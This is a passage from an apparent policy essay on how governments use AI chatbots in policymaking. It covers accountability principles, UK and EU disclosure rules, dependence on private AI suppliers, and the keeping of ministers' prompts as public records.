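The CRAFT principles, from researchers at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, apply to policymaking in general. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Policymakers should choose their tools deliberately and stay able to work without them, check an AI model's output against original sources, and look for groups or views that the model has left out. A named person should answer for each decision the model contributed to.

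Policymakers should also disclose more as the model's role moves from polishing language to supplying substance. Fourie and colleagues argue for this because people need to know how officials made a policy before they can accept it as legitimate. They do not base the duty on plagiarism, since they think a model is not an author anyone could steal from. They disclose that a language model helped them collect sources, criticise the text and draft the summary table.

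In an options paper, changes to language are hard to separate from changes to substance. Changing the order of the packages, or calling one "targeted protection", might look like editing but could affect which one ministers choose. The principles also do not cover what a record should contain, how long officials should keep it or who may read it. Academics proposed the principles, so no government has to follow them.

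### Rules in Britain and the European Union

British ministers answer to Parliament for their decisions, and no rule lets them pass that duty to software. Central government departments must also list in a public register the algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The entries describe each tool but don't include conversations with it, so a reader could learn that a department uses a chatbot to summarise evidence, but couldn't see its answers to a minister about closing schools.

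The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives the public a right to request recorded information, which can include AI prompts. But departments may withhold information about how they developed a policy if secrecy serves the public interest more than disclosure would. A request about the epidemic would probably fall under this exemption while the ministers were still deciding.

The EU's AI Act reserves its detailed duties on logging and human oversight for a list of high-risk uses, such as deciding who qualifies for welfare benefits or helping judges apply the law. The list does not include advising ministers on general policy, and the Act excludes systems that governments use only for defence or national security. The Act may therefore give more protection to a jobseeker claiming benefits than to a whole country whose cabinet uses AI to choose an epidemic policy. This difference is understandable,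 because a jobseeker has little power against an agency while a cabinet has to face voters, but voters can judge the cabinet's use of AI only if they know about it.

### Dependence on private suppliers

Governments rarely build the most capable models themselves. Nguyen describes the United States as a major customer for a technology it did not design, cannot replicate and cannot easily give up. A supplier can change a model or its terms of use. Agencies that own a system can also gain influence over other agencies.

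The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred its use in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that national security staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

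Supporters of these terms can argue that an elected government, not a company, should decide how to use its tools, and that a model must stay available during a crisis. The rule on changes would also make records more useful, because officials would know which version of the model they had used. Critics can reply that a supplier's limits may be one of the few outside checks on a government that interprets the law in its own favour. As Nguyen and Horowitz explain, the memorandum does not settle whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits.

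A government's AI tools can change quickly. In the summer of 2025, more than 6,000 people in Britain were using Redbox, a government chatbot that the consultancy Accenture had helped build using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft had made a rival free to many departments. An inquiry into advice from Redbox might have to question the civil service, Accenture and a model developer about a tool that no longer existed.

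An open model would ease this problem because a government can download it and run it itself. Officials could keep an exact copy and put the same question to it years later, although it might give worse advice than the best commercial models. Switzerland's GovGPT uses an open model from Meta. Whichever model officials choose, they should be able to continue their work without it. A statistician could redo the ministers' scoring table by hand in an hour, but the epidemic forecast would be much harder to replace.

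### Secret prompts and public records

Outsiders have seen few of the prompts that ministers write. *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain seven questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT. They were fairly harmless, such as which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious", a legal term for requests that place an unjustified burden on an authority.

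Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used chatbots for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. But when AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Both statements could be true if the ministry counts this as private use. Ministers could then very easily avoid public records requests, even though their thoughts about policy presumably affect their work.

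Without records, people can only guess how much a chatbot influenced a decision. In April 2025, observers worked out the formula behind the Trump administration's new tariffs and found that several chatbots suggested the same one when asked how to fix trade deficits, though the chatbots warned that it was far too simple. AlgorithmWatch suspects that officials took the formula from a chatbot but admits it cannot prove this. The formula is so simple that officials could also have reached it on their own.

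Governments have good reasons to keep some prompts secret for a time. A health minister ought to be able to ask how many people would die if the government did nothing, without the question appearing in a newspaper the next day. An enemy could learn what a leader fears from prompts about a military crisis. If every prompt became public immediately, ministers would probably ask their real questions on private phones.

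Inquiries can often see documents that the public cannot. In 2023 the High Court rejected the British government's attempt to withhold some of Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages from the Covid inquiry, but other ministers' messages from the pandemic no longer existed. The ministers in the example could publish the one-page record when they announce their decision, leaving out the dissent if necessary, and seal the prompts and answers for a later inquiry. They need not keep trivial questions, but if a chatbot supplied a figure, an option or a recommendation that reached the meeting, officials should keep the conversation, even if it took place on a minister's own phone.
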